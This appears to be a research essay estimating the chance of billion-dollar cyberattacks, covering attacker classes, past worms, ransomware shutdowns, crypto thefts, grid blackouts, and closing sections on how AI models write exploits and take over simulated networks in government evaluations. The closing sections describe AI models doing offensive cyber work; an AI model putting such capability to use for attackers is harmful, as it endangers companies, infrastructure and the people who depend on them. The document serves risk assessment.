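The experts gave TA4 states only a 55% chance of completing the remaining tasks and building a worm once they had an exploit. That is strangely low, given that North Korea released WannaCry four weeks after the exploit it used was leaked. The experts may have thought that modern defences had made the job harder, or they may not have counted a worm as faulty as WannaCry as a success. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of about 100% seems more accurate for a state with a year to work.

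More fundamentally, the survey asked whether attackers could develop an elite exploit, but an attacker only needs to have one. Under the definition of end-to-end capability, North Korea might have counted as incapable of releasing WannaCry. A state could also steal or buy an exploit. An operation with a $10 million budget could cover the $7 million that the broker Crowdfense has offered for its most expensive exploits, though a country under sanctions may struggle to find a seller.

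For these reasons, the chance that TA4 could launch such an attack is probably higher than the estimated 33%, but any particular figure would be hard to defend. The usual claim that only the top classes are capable is well founded for the United States at the top and lone hackers at the bottom, but it is mostly guesswork for the 110 to 1,050 criminal groups, companies and states in between.

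## Would the capable attackers do it?

States that could release a worm that does a billion dollars of damage have strong reasons not to, and most of the people likeliest to release one for fun lack the ability. Halstead and Righetti and both groups they surveyed agree that willingness is highest among hobbyists and much lower among the top states, partly because states have more to lose and partly because there are far more hobbyists.

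### Why people have released worms

Halstead and Righetti looked for a motive behind each of the 17 major worms since 1999. Some worms appear in the table more than once because the evidence fits several motives.

| Aim | Clear cases | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry | SoBig, MyDoom |
| Damage to a chosen target | Yaha, NotPetya | CodeRed, MyDoom |
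| Widespread destruction | None | Melissa, ILOVEYOU, CodeRed, Sasser |
| Proof of skill | None | ILOVEYOU, Sasser |

The criminals behind Storm Worm, for example, charged a fee to knock anti-spam websites and security firms offline. The motives for the other five worms are unknown. Since none of the five offered an obvious way to make money, Halstead and Righetti assume the worms' creators wanted either to cause destruction or to show off. Some may instead have been accidents. Melissa's author said he didn't intend the damage, and an experiment that escaped would leave much the same evidence as a deliberate release.

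The attackers behind the four worms that damaged data had no common motive. North Korea apparently wanted money from WannaCry, Russia wanted to hurt Ukraine with NotPetya, ILOVEYOU's creator may have wanted to prove his skill, and nobody knows what SirCam was for. The early record therefore shows that many individuals were willing to cause disruption, but it provides much weaker evidence that they would destroy data.

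Attackers can also cause a worldwide disaster without intending to. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine and presumably did not foresee the harm to Russian companies. A substantial part of the worm's total damage was probably accidental.

### What holds criminals back

Criminals mainly fear the police. Conficker's makers held back because the worm had spread so widely that it attracted security researchers around the world. Even Russia, which usually tolerates its cybercriminals, arrested members of DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. A worm would be harder for a government to tolerate, because it could cause disputes with many countries at once and might also infect computers in the criminals' own country.

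Worms are also a poor way to collect ransoms. Ransomware gangs often negotiate at length with each victim, which makes sense for a rich company but not for hundreds of thousands of ordinary computer owners. The bitcoin addresses linked to the WannaCry worm received about $250,000, or roughly one dollar per infected computer. Errors in the payment system partly explain the low total, but a criminal group would probably still earn more by choosing its victims.

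These arguments don't apply to terrorists, whom GovAI places in the same class as criminal groups. A terrorist organisation might welcome the attention and accept the legal risk. No terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm, and Halstead and Righetti argue that a group behind any of the unattributed worms would probably have claimed credit.

### What holds states back

A state has to consider retaliation. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, says that other states know the United States might not limit its response to cyberspace. An attack could also damage the attacker's own side, as Russia's NotPetya did. Russia has not released another such worm since, although this could also be because it lacked suitable exploits or preferred to use them elsewhere.

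Espionage is usually a better use of an elite exploit. Governments tolerate spying by their rivals to some extent, whereas a destructive attack invites a response and uses up the exploit. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use the best offensive resources on everything. A state that wants to destroy something may also find bombs more effective.

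None of this prevents accidents. The former officials and security experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. WannaCry may have escaped before its makers were ready to release it. An estimate of attackers' willingness doesn't include this risk.

North Korea is the main exception among states. It is already under heavy sanctions, so it has less to fear from diplomatic retaliation, and it has few internet-facing systems that a worm could damage. It has also released a worm before, WannaCry. However, a new worm could hit China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, and North Korea has found far better ways to raise money. Its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Sabin (2026), in *AI gives government hackers a dangerous edge*, reports that they also carried out a record theft from the cryptocurrency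 exchange Binance in late October, apparently worth $6.3 billion. That is about 25,000 times what WannaCry's addresses received, so North Korea no longer has much financial reason to release a worm.

### The estimates

These are the median estimates of each class's willingness:

| Class | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
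| TA4 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The medians are close together for lone attackers but far apart for groups and states. Individual respondents disagreed even more, with answers for every class ranging from close to 0% to more than 60%. The expert column again comes from only four people.

Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their figures for TA3, TA4 and TA5, and some of their reasoning is doubtful. For TA3, they argue that there are 10 to 100 times as many lone attackers as groups, so the groups' willingness should be lower by a similar factor. But their table lists 100 to 1,000 groups and about a million hobbyists, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The number of hobbyists is also a weak basis for estimating the groups' willingness, because criminal businesses differ from hobbyists in more than how many there are.

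For TA4, they assume that North Korea could have launched a major worm at any time from 1998 to 2009. Because it launched none, they infer an upper bound of 8% a year, or one attack in twelve years. But 8% isn't really an upper bound, because even at that rate there would be a 37% chance of no attack in twelve years. A 95% upper limit would be about 22%, which is consistent with the forecasters' 18% but not with the experts' 57%. The experts could still be right if North Korea wasn't capable in those years, or if TA4 states have since become more willing.

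The experts' 35% for TA5 is also hard to reconcile with the past. At that rate, states would launch such an attack about every three years. They have almost certainly been able to do so for decades, yet NotPetya is the only known case. Either the experts thought the world had become much more dangerous, or their figure is too high.

### Willingness per attacker

We can remove the effect of class size by working out the average chance per member that would produce the paper's figures, assuming that members are equally willing and decide independently.

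| Class | Willingness of the class | Estimated members | Average chance per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 99% | 1 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| TA2 | 85% | 10,000–100,000 | 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 53,000 |
| TA3 | 4% | 100–1,000 | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 25,000 |
| TA4 | 4% | 10–50 | 1 in 250 to 1 in 1,200 |
| TA5 | 3% | 5 | 1 in 160 |

This reverses the pattern, making the average top state more than a thousand times as likely as the average hobbyist to be willing to attack. That could be right, since most hobbyists have no interest in damaging strangers' computers, while a state at war may have a reason to.

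The per-member figures for lone attackers could be far too low, though. Once a class reaches 99%, its percentage can hardly rise further, so it would be about the same whether five hobbyists were willing or five thousand. This matters little while almost none of them are capable, but it would matter a great deal if many became capable.

### From willingness to a yearly chance

In symbols, the chance that class *i* attacks within a year is

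p*ᵢ* = capability*ᵢ* × willingness*ᵢ*

The chance that a class does not attack is 1 − p*ᵢ*. Multiplying these values across the five classes gives the chance that nobody attacks, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one attack:

P(any attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Adding the five chances would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it. Multiplying P(any attack) by the damage gives the expected damage from the first attack. Halstead and Righetti count only the first attack because it might lead to better defences or inspire copycats, and either would change the risk of later attacks.

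For TA4, for example, multiplying Halstead and Righetti's estimates of 33% capability and 4% willingness gives 1.3% a year. The table does the same for every class using the medians, but only as an illustration. Their published results come from a simulation that drew many values from a range for each estimate.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
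| TA2 | 0.007% | About 0% | 0.03% |
| TA3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11.3% |
| TA4 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| TA5 | 2.9% | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| Any attack | 4.2% | 38.0% | 25.6% |

The totals differ by a factor of nine, and the likely attackers differ too. Most of the risk comes from the top states in the authors' and experts' estimates, but from criminal groups and the second tier of states in the forecasters'. The experts' total depends almost entirely on the 35% willingness they gave TA5. If that figure were 3%, as the authors think, the total would fall from 38% to about 11%.

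The formula gives the chance of at least one attack in a year, which happened in one year out of sixteen, or 6%. The historical base rate of 13% a year lies between these results but isn't quite comparable, because it counts the two attacks of 2017 separately. If the true chance had been 38% throughout, the probability of seeing at most one such year would have been only about 0.5%. With a true chance of 26%, it would have been about 6%.

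The 4% figure fits the record best, but this fit is weak evidence for it because the formula leaves out leaked exploits, the only way such attacks have happened since 2009.

Respondents also gave lower answers to a more direct question than the formula implies. In the first wave of the survey, the median expert gave about a 12% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the median forecaster about 5%. Even if only half of all billion-dollar worms reached $10 billion, the formula would give 19% for experts and 13% for forecasters. The two waves had different respondents, especially among the experts, so the answers need not match exactly, but the gap suggests that multiplying the medians overstates how likely respondents thought the overall risk was.

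### What an attack would cost on average

If an attack did $10 billion of damage, the expected damage would be about $0.4 billion a year on the authors' figures, $3.8 billion on the experts' and $2.6 billion on the forecasters'. These numbers depend heavily on how likely the very worst attacks are. Suppose that 90% of attacks fall within Halstead and Righetti's range of $1 billion to $150 billion, and that damage follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Half of all attacks would then do less than about $12 billion of damage, but the average would be about $39 billion. The expected damage would rise to $1.6 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion a year, respectively.

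The last two figures match the median answers respondents gave when the survey asked directly about total yearly damage from such worms. Those answers were about $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for forecasters. Halstead and Righetti consider them implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. That objection is fair, but the medians in their own model can produce the same totals, so anyone who rejects the direct answers should also doubt the experts' and forecasters' estimates of willingness.

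### When the willing are not the able

The formula treats capability and willingness as independent within a class. This is a particular problem for TA3, where the forecasters put capability at 12.5% and willingness at 90%. They may well have had different groups in mind for the two answers. Spyware firms are probably the most capable members of the class, but releasing a destructive worm would ruin their business. Terrorists may be the most willing, but there is little sign that they have the skill. Multiplying the two numbers in effect combines the spyware firms' skill with the terrorists' willingness, so the forecasters' 11.3% is probably too high.

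For lone professionals, the formula may instead give too low a figure. Suppose there are 50,000 of them and the paper's 0.008% capability means that four could build the worm. If two of the 50,000 are willing, the chance that one of them is also capable is about 0.016%. If 500 are willing, it is about 4%. Both cases are consistent with a class willingness of 85% or more, but the formula gives 0.007%. To tell the cases apart, the survey would have to ask how many people are willing and how skilled they are.

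### War as the changed condition

Halstead and Righetti think states are more likely to use destructive worms in wartime, and NotPetya came during Russia's conflict with Ukraine. As one check on their TA5 estimate, they multiply a 0.4–4% yearly chance of war between TA5 states by a 20–50% chance that such a war would lead to a worm attack, which gives 0.1–2% a year. But Ukraine is not a TA5 state, so this calculation excludes the only war that has produced such a worm.

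The survey also closed in January 2026, so it would not reflect the war that began at the end of February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a TA4 state.

On 11 March, an attack disrupted tens of thousands of computers at Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan, according to NDTV. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers wiped thousands of systems. A group called Handala claimed the attack as retaliation for an American missile strike on an Iranian school. Stone and Bleiberg (2026) report that the group chose Stryker for its connections with Israel and the US military. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim credit for the hack, and it seized four domains linked to the operation. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that the site was back a day later. The threat of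 police action evidently restrains people who work for a government much less than it restrains a criminal gang.

The attack on Stryker stopped its ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, according to MedTech Dive. The company gave no figure for the cost, but its sales for the quarter grew by 2.6% to $6 billion. Even if they would otherwise have grown by 10%, the shortfall was about $430 million, and the chief executive expected the distortions to even out over the year. Lost sales alone probably did not bring the cost of the attack to a billion dollars.

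Other governments describe a wider campaign. *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports the Emirati official Mohamed Al Kuwaiti's claim that Iran used wipers to erase systems and cause as much disruption as possible. Israel's cyber chief counted 4,800 Iranian attacks after the war began, compared with about 1,600 in June 2025, according to The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026). The count alone is weak evidence of how destructive the attacks were, and both officials represent countries that Iran has attacked. But a Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Political Wire's *Iran’s New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026), also describes Iran as more willing to cause real-world harm and to attack a wider range of targets.

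States may also fear retaliation less when they can hide their role in an attack. In early November, hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores in one night. A former FBI official told Sabin that the attack looked like a state pretending to be a criminal group and named Russia as a reasonable first suspect, while others saw possible links to Iran. Nobody has established who did it, which makes it difficult to punish either country.

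The war is good evidence that a TA4 state will destroy data when it is under attack. A country already being bombed has less to fear from retaliation. The war is weaker evidence that Iran would release a worm, because wiping one chosen company's computers, unlike releasing a worm, carries little risk of damaging Iran's networks or those of its friends.

Even so, an estimate of willingness for an average year can be badly wrong in wartime. If the war raised TA4's willingness to 50%, from the authors' estimate of 4%, and nothing else changed, the estimated yearly chance of an attack would rise from 4% to 19%.

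## Does the limit hold for other kinds of attack?

Halstead and Righetti's capability estimates apply only to worms that damage data. An attacker can also cause a billion-dollar loss by stopping one company that many others rely on, and criminal groups have apparently done so twice since the start of 2024. The victims were an American payment processor and a British carmaker.

### Two expensive shutdowns

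Change Healthcare handles claims and payments between American insurers and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In February 2024 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, encrypted the company's systems. The chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that had no second security check. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million. It put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion in 2024, roughly 140 times the ransom. More than two-thirds of those costs came from responding to the attack, and the rest was lost business.

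This total excludes losses at the hospitals and pharmacies that could not bill insurers for weeks. UnitedHealth lent them about $9 billion without interest, but the loans don't add to the damage, because insurers still owed most of the money. The hospitals' actual losses were staff time and any claims they never managed to file. Several government bodies have also sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect consumers' data, as Surnow notes. A settlement would raise the company's loss but mostly be a transfer.

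After a cyberattack in late August 2025, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its computer systems, and its factories stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September. More than three weeks into the stoppage, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended it to 1 October while the company worked out a timeline for restarting.

The usual estimate of the JLR attack's cost, £1.9 billion, comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by their cost and the number of people affected. Wells (2025) gives the modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* lists lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain interruption among the costs the centre counts. BusinessCloud reports that most of the loss was in manufacturing output.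 The attackers hit only JLR, but the stoppage affected more than 5,000 British organisations, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025).

The estimate is for the whole British economy. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* converts it to $2.6 billion but wrongly describes it as the company's own cost, and counts £1.5 billion of government support as part of that cost. The support was a loan guarantee, which costs taxpayers nothing unless the borrower defaults. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* also cites analysts who put losses at about £50 million a week. Over five weeks that makes £250 million, or 13% of the centre's total. The analysts were probably measuring only JLR's lost profit.

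JLR may also have recovered some of the lost output by building postponed cars once its factories reopened, and a customer who bought a German car instead moved the sale abroad rather than eliminating it. But the true cost would be below $1 billion only if the centre's estimate were more than two and a half times too high. The shutdown of one company therefore probably cost about as much as WannaCry, which infected 230,000 computers.

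Who attacked Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is less clear. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loosely affiliated hacking collective that would rank as TA3 at most. This link is weaker than an indictment, so the JLR case is better evidence of how much damage one intrusion can do than of who can do it. Change Healthcare is a clearer example of an attack by a criminal group.

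### Why one victim can be enough

The cost of an attack has little to do with the damage it does. The cost depends on how hard the victim is to break into, and the damage depends on how much stops when the victim stops, for how long, and how much of the lost output people can make up afterwards. A carmaker with thousands of suppliers may be no harder to break into than a firm with none, but when it stops ordering parts, its suppliers have to stop too. If JLR's attackers had spent the entire OC3 budget of $1 million, the damage would still have been 2,600 times what they spent.

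Criminals are also more willing to shut down one large company than to release a worm, because worms are a poor way to collect ransoms and a firm losing millions of dollars a day has a strong reason to pay. Criminals attack such firms all the time, and they can cause a billion dollars of damage without intending to.

But very few of those attacks cost close to a billion dollars. Change Healthcare and JLR are exceptions among thousands of ransomware attacks, and the groups responsible may have been lucky in whom they managed to break into. Two such attacks since 2009 would match the rate for data-damaging worms, about 13% a year, though both came in the last two years of the period. They show that some criminal groups can sometimes cause this much damage, but not that a particular group could choose a central company and halt its operations within a year, which is how GovAI defines capability.

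The most extreme losses do seem to have grown. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to AI, cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that they had quadrupled in size since 2017. It also gives the example of Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware campaign against its government. The attacker was Conti, the criminal group with about a hundred staff. A national emergency is a large effect for a group that size, though it doesn't measure economic damage.

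A 2024 accident gives a rough idea of how much damage can spread through a single supplier. The security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, and airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and banks stopped processing transactions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the cost at over $5 billion. A deliberate attack could cost more, because CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers recover, while an attacker who controlled the same update system could have sent out a wiper, which is malware that destroys data.

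Getting control of such a system may be difficult. The two best-known attacks through a supplier's updates are NotPetya and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and the US government attributes both to Russia. A security firm presumably guards its updates better than most companies guard their office networks. But many healthcare organizations depended on Change Healthcare, and criminals still got in through a portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, a basic precaution.

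### Worms in shared code

A supplier can also be a public library of code. Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main library of packages for JavaScript. It stole passwords and access keys from programmers, then used the keys to copy itself into the packages those programmers maintained. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 infected packages.

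A second version appeared in November 2025 and created more than 25,000 code repositories containing stolen secrets, according to the security firm Wiz. This version could also delete a programmer's files if it failed to steal anything or spread further. The researchers who first analysed the two outbreaks could not say who was behind them. Those at Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that the attacker had used an AI model to write part of the September version.

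The losses with known dollar amounts are small. In December 2025, thieves stole about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency. The company thought they had probably used keys exposed in the November outbreak. It would take almost 120 thefts of that size to reach a billion dollars. Even if each of the 25,000 repositories represented one wrecked computer, and each computer cost about $17,000, as in NotPetya, the damage would have been around $425 million.

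The Shai-Hulud worm spread with stolen keys, which counts against the idea that a worm needs an elite exploit to spread in the 2020s. But it spread among programmers, a small share of the world's computer users, and mostly stole data instead of destroying it. A more destructive version could do far more harm if infected packages reached the products that companies ship to their customers, as happened with the accounting software that spread NotPetya. Nobody has yet shown that this would be easy, and people would also quickly notice a worm that destroyed data on that scale.

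### Stolen billions

Two of the largest losses since the start of 2025 were thefts, and North Korea, a TA4 state, is the suspect in both. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. The analysis firm Elliptic called the Binance theft "almost certainly the single largest known theft of any kind" (Reuters, *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, 2026).

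The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI holds the same group responsible for the Bybit theft. Chainalysis and TRM Labs, two firms that trace cryptocurrency, had already blamed North Korea with high confidence by the day after the Binance theft (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*). North Korea denies it. The attribution looks solid, although the agencies and the firms probably relied on much of the same transaction data.

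*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on 3 November. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and whom he worked with. In September they approached one of his colleagues, who was looking for a new job. They invented a company, held several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and gave him a coding test that contained malware. From his computer they reached two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, and nine days later they took the money, most of it within about 20 minutes.

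This took patience and several people, but it doesn't seem to have taken a hundred. Ten people working full time for all five months would add up to about four person-years, slightly less than the OC3 benchmark. The thieves also didn't need a state to launder the money. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese criminal networks for a lump sum or a percentage. Another criminal group could presumably hire the same networks.

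No ordinary criminals have stolen a billion dollars from an exchange, and part of the reason may be that they can't fail as often as North Korea can. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats this year. Some of those may have been minor, but a group that risks arrest each time would struggle to keep trying like that. North Korea also benefits from practice. Chainalysis attributes almost 90% of this year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks to North Korea, and puts the average loss per attack at $185 million, up from $50 million in 2021. A criminal group may have enough people for such an operation but lack the experience that made this one work.

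In the Binance theft, the attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools, together with the compromised computer, to take control of the two developers' systems. It is uncertain whether they also used their own AI models. Experts suspect that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive employees, but this is unconfirmed (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Elliptic's co-founder thought the laundering was automated under human supervision and probably did not involve an AI agent, even though the thieves moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. TRM Labs saw close similarities to the Bybit theft, which took place before AI models became good at writing exploits. The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that AI made the Binance theft possible.

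These amounts are mostly money that changed hands, so they shouldn't be counted alongside the damage from a worm. Binance promised to cover all its customers' losses and set aside $6.34 billion of its own money for this. By 3 November other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. If Binance gets that back, it will have lost about $3.5 billion, and North Korea and its launderers will have gained roughly the same amount. The loss to the world is mainly the cost of the investigation and a few days in which customers could not withdraw their money. The most serious harm may come from the weapons programme that North Korea funds with stolen money, but a measure of economic damage doesn't include that.

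### A blackout that costs $100 billion

An attack that causes $100 billion in losses may require resources far beyond those of any criminal group. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the grid would do that much damage only if it left around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about $143 per person per day. American output is around $240 per person per day, so the estimate implies that a blackout wipes out about 60% of economic activity in the affected area, which seems reasonable.

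The study puts such a blackout four orders of magnitude beyond any grid cyberattack on record. One of the worst so far, in Ukraine in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A hundred million people without power for a week makes 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. (Most customers are households, so counting people on both sides would bring the ratio down to perhaps 5,000.)

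Lloyd's described a blackout of about this size in 2015. In its scenario, an attack on generators cut power to 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington, D.C., and cost insurers up to $71 billion, according to Fortune (2015). Lloyd's gave the scenario a likelihood of 1 in 200, but that is a standard benchmark for testing whether insurers can survive a bad year, so it is weak evidence of how hard the attack would be.

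In its study, GovAI assessed that difficulty for two ways of causing the blackout: damaging critical equipment physically, or setting off a chain of failures across the grid and then keeping the power off. Neither had a single bottleneck comparable to the elite exploit in a worm. The limit seems to be the capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already have this capacity, but GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation strongly discourages them from using it outside a war.

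Starting a blackout is much easier than prolonging one. Engineers begin to restore power within hours, so an attacker who wants the outage to last a week has to stop them in many places at once. This is compatible with some older analyses that make the job sound easier. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, mentions a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages in a grid with about 55,000 substations.

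### One target or many

The number of targets strongly affects an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling any one target on the chosen day, independently of the rest. The chance of disabling all of 50 targets is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the attacker prepares 10 spare targets, the chance of disabling at least 50 of the 60 is about 97%.

But the attacker needs people who understand the equipment at each extra target, and has to keep every intrusion hidden until the others are ready. If each intrusion has only a 2% chance of being discovered before then, the chance that defenders find at least one of the 60 is 1 − 0.98^60, or 70%. They would then search for the others. An attacker with plenty of money but few trained people would find such an attack very hard.

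A worm's author mostly avoids the problem by reusing one exploit on every victim, but writing that exploit takes rare skill. Someone who attacks a single central company needs neither that skill nor a large staff.

| Attack | Separate break-ins | What is scarce | Size of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of a central company | One company | A way into a company that many others need | About $2.6 billion (JLR) |
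| Theft from an exchange | One company | Patience and experience | $6.3 billion, mostly a transfer (Binance) |
| Data-damaging worm | Automatic after release | An elite exploit, or some substitute for it | About $10 billion (NotPetya) |
| Week-long blackout of 100 million people | Dozens to hundreds | Skilled teams that can work together | $100 billion (hypothetical) |

The resources an attacker needs therefore depend on the kind of attack as well as the size of the loss. A criminal group may be able to cause $2 billion of damage by halting a carmaker's production but unable to cause as much with a worm. The claim that only states can do a billion dollars of damage is plausible for data-damaging worms but already false for cyberattacks in general.

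### Smaller blackouts

GovAI writes that grid attacks causing $10 billion in losses appear "qualitatively easier" than those causing $100 billion. At $143 per person per day, an attack would reach $10 billion by cutting power to 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The one-day outage is more worrying because the attacker would only have to keep engineers from restoring the grid for a day.

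Something similar happened by accident in August 2003, when a few overloaded power lines in Ohio and a failure in alarm software led to a blackout across parts of the United States and Canada. It affected about 50 million people, most of them for a day or two, and official estimates put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. The United States has since made reliability standards compulsory. Such a chain of failures depends on demand, weather and operators' mistakes, so an attacker would need either good knowledge of the grid or a lot of luck to cause one deliberately.

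Murray and colleagues model attacks on individual American utilities. In one scenario the target is a mid-size regional company with about 500,000 customers, and in another it is a large one with 7 to 9 million. They describe an outcome in which about a million customers lose power. If each customer represents two and a half people, the outage would cost about $360 million a day at GovAI's rate. The damage would pass $1 billion in three days and reach $10 billion in four weeks. A successful attack on one utility could therefore cause $1 billion in damage, but $10 billion would probably require attacks on several utilities or a failure that spread.

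In one of these scenarios, the attacker wants the option of cutting off a large part of the grid in a future crisis. It aims to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. States already seem to be preparing for something like this. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* describes strong evidence that China has gained access to American energy systems without causing outages. It also reports that US Cyber Command apparently switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. China and the United States are both TA5 states, and neither case shows that a less capable attacker could do the same. Criminals also break into utilities, but mostly into office computers, which companies usually keep separate from the systems that control the power.

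GovAI considers the $10 billion attack a more useful warning threshold for AI risk than the $100 billion one. A model that let people with little skill black out a third of the country would probably create worse dangers elsewhere, so developers would need strong safeguards anyway. A model that helped a top state do the same might change the risk very little, because such a state may already have the capacity. But AI could plausibly let an attacker cause a smaller blackout that it couldn't cause otherwise.

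## How far has AI lowered the bar?

The more of an attack that someone can do at a computer, the more an AI model lowers the bar for it. A model replaces skilled labour more directly than it replaces the other resources in RAND's definitions. An OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals because one person rarely has all the necessary skills or enough hours, and a model supplies some of both. It also saves time, because many copies can work in parallel without rest. Attackers then need less money, since wages make up nearly all the cost of developing an exploit.

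The attacker may not have to pay for the model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a lone hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers. AI can also do some of the infrastructure setup. The same report describes Russian state hackers who used it to register internet domains and configure servers.

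A model can't give its user legal cover. Stolen keys help attackers hide because their activity appears under a customer's name, but a state's hackers are safe from their own police even when they are publicly identified. A model also can't walk past a guard, tap a telephone network or take a job inside a power plant. It can do part of a human agent's work online, such as deceiving an employee, which may take only messages and a video call.

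AI could lower the bar much further for a worm like WannaCry than for the sabotage of a guarded plant, as in the Stuxnet operation. Almost all the cost of WannaCry and the exploit it used was labour, which AI could reduce. Stuxnet's malware and exploits made up at most 2% of the operation's cost, so a model that wrote them for free would have saved very little.

### Writing exploits

The clearest measure of progress comes from work on the Firefox browser. In a two-week project with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, 14 of them serious. Anthropic then had the model try to write exploits for these flaws. According to Halstead and Righetti, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of a modern browser's defences.

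Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws and partly succeeded on 29 more attempts. If it had about as many attempts as Opus 4.6, its success rate was about ninety times higher. The 181 exploits repeatedly target a small set of flaws, so they are better evidence that Mythos can exploit those flaws reliably than that it can exploit a wide variety. If Mythos was tested in the same environment as Opus 4.6, as the comparison implies, the exploits don't show that it could get past the defences missing from that environment.

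Mythos was also fast. Given 21 flaws in the core of Windows made public over two months, it wrote exploits demonstrating 18 of them, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. These exploits may need more work before an attacker can rely on them. But WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. An attacker who needs only hours would have much longer to use a flaw before most people have updated.

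Halstead and Righetti found no single exploit by Mythos that met all their criteria for an elite exploit. The closest took full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without action by the victim, but far fewer than 10 million computers run FreeBSD. They also point out that expert teams with very large computing budgets produced these results. A lone professional with the same model might achieve much less.

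### Breaking into a network

Writing an exploit is one step in an attack. To test whether models can carry out a whole attack, the UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and counts how often a model takes control of them. The earlier results in the table are from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute published the results for its hardest network, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026.

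| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
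| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

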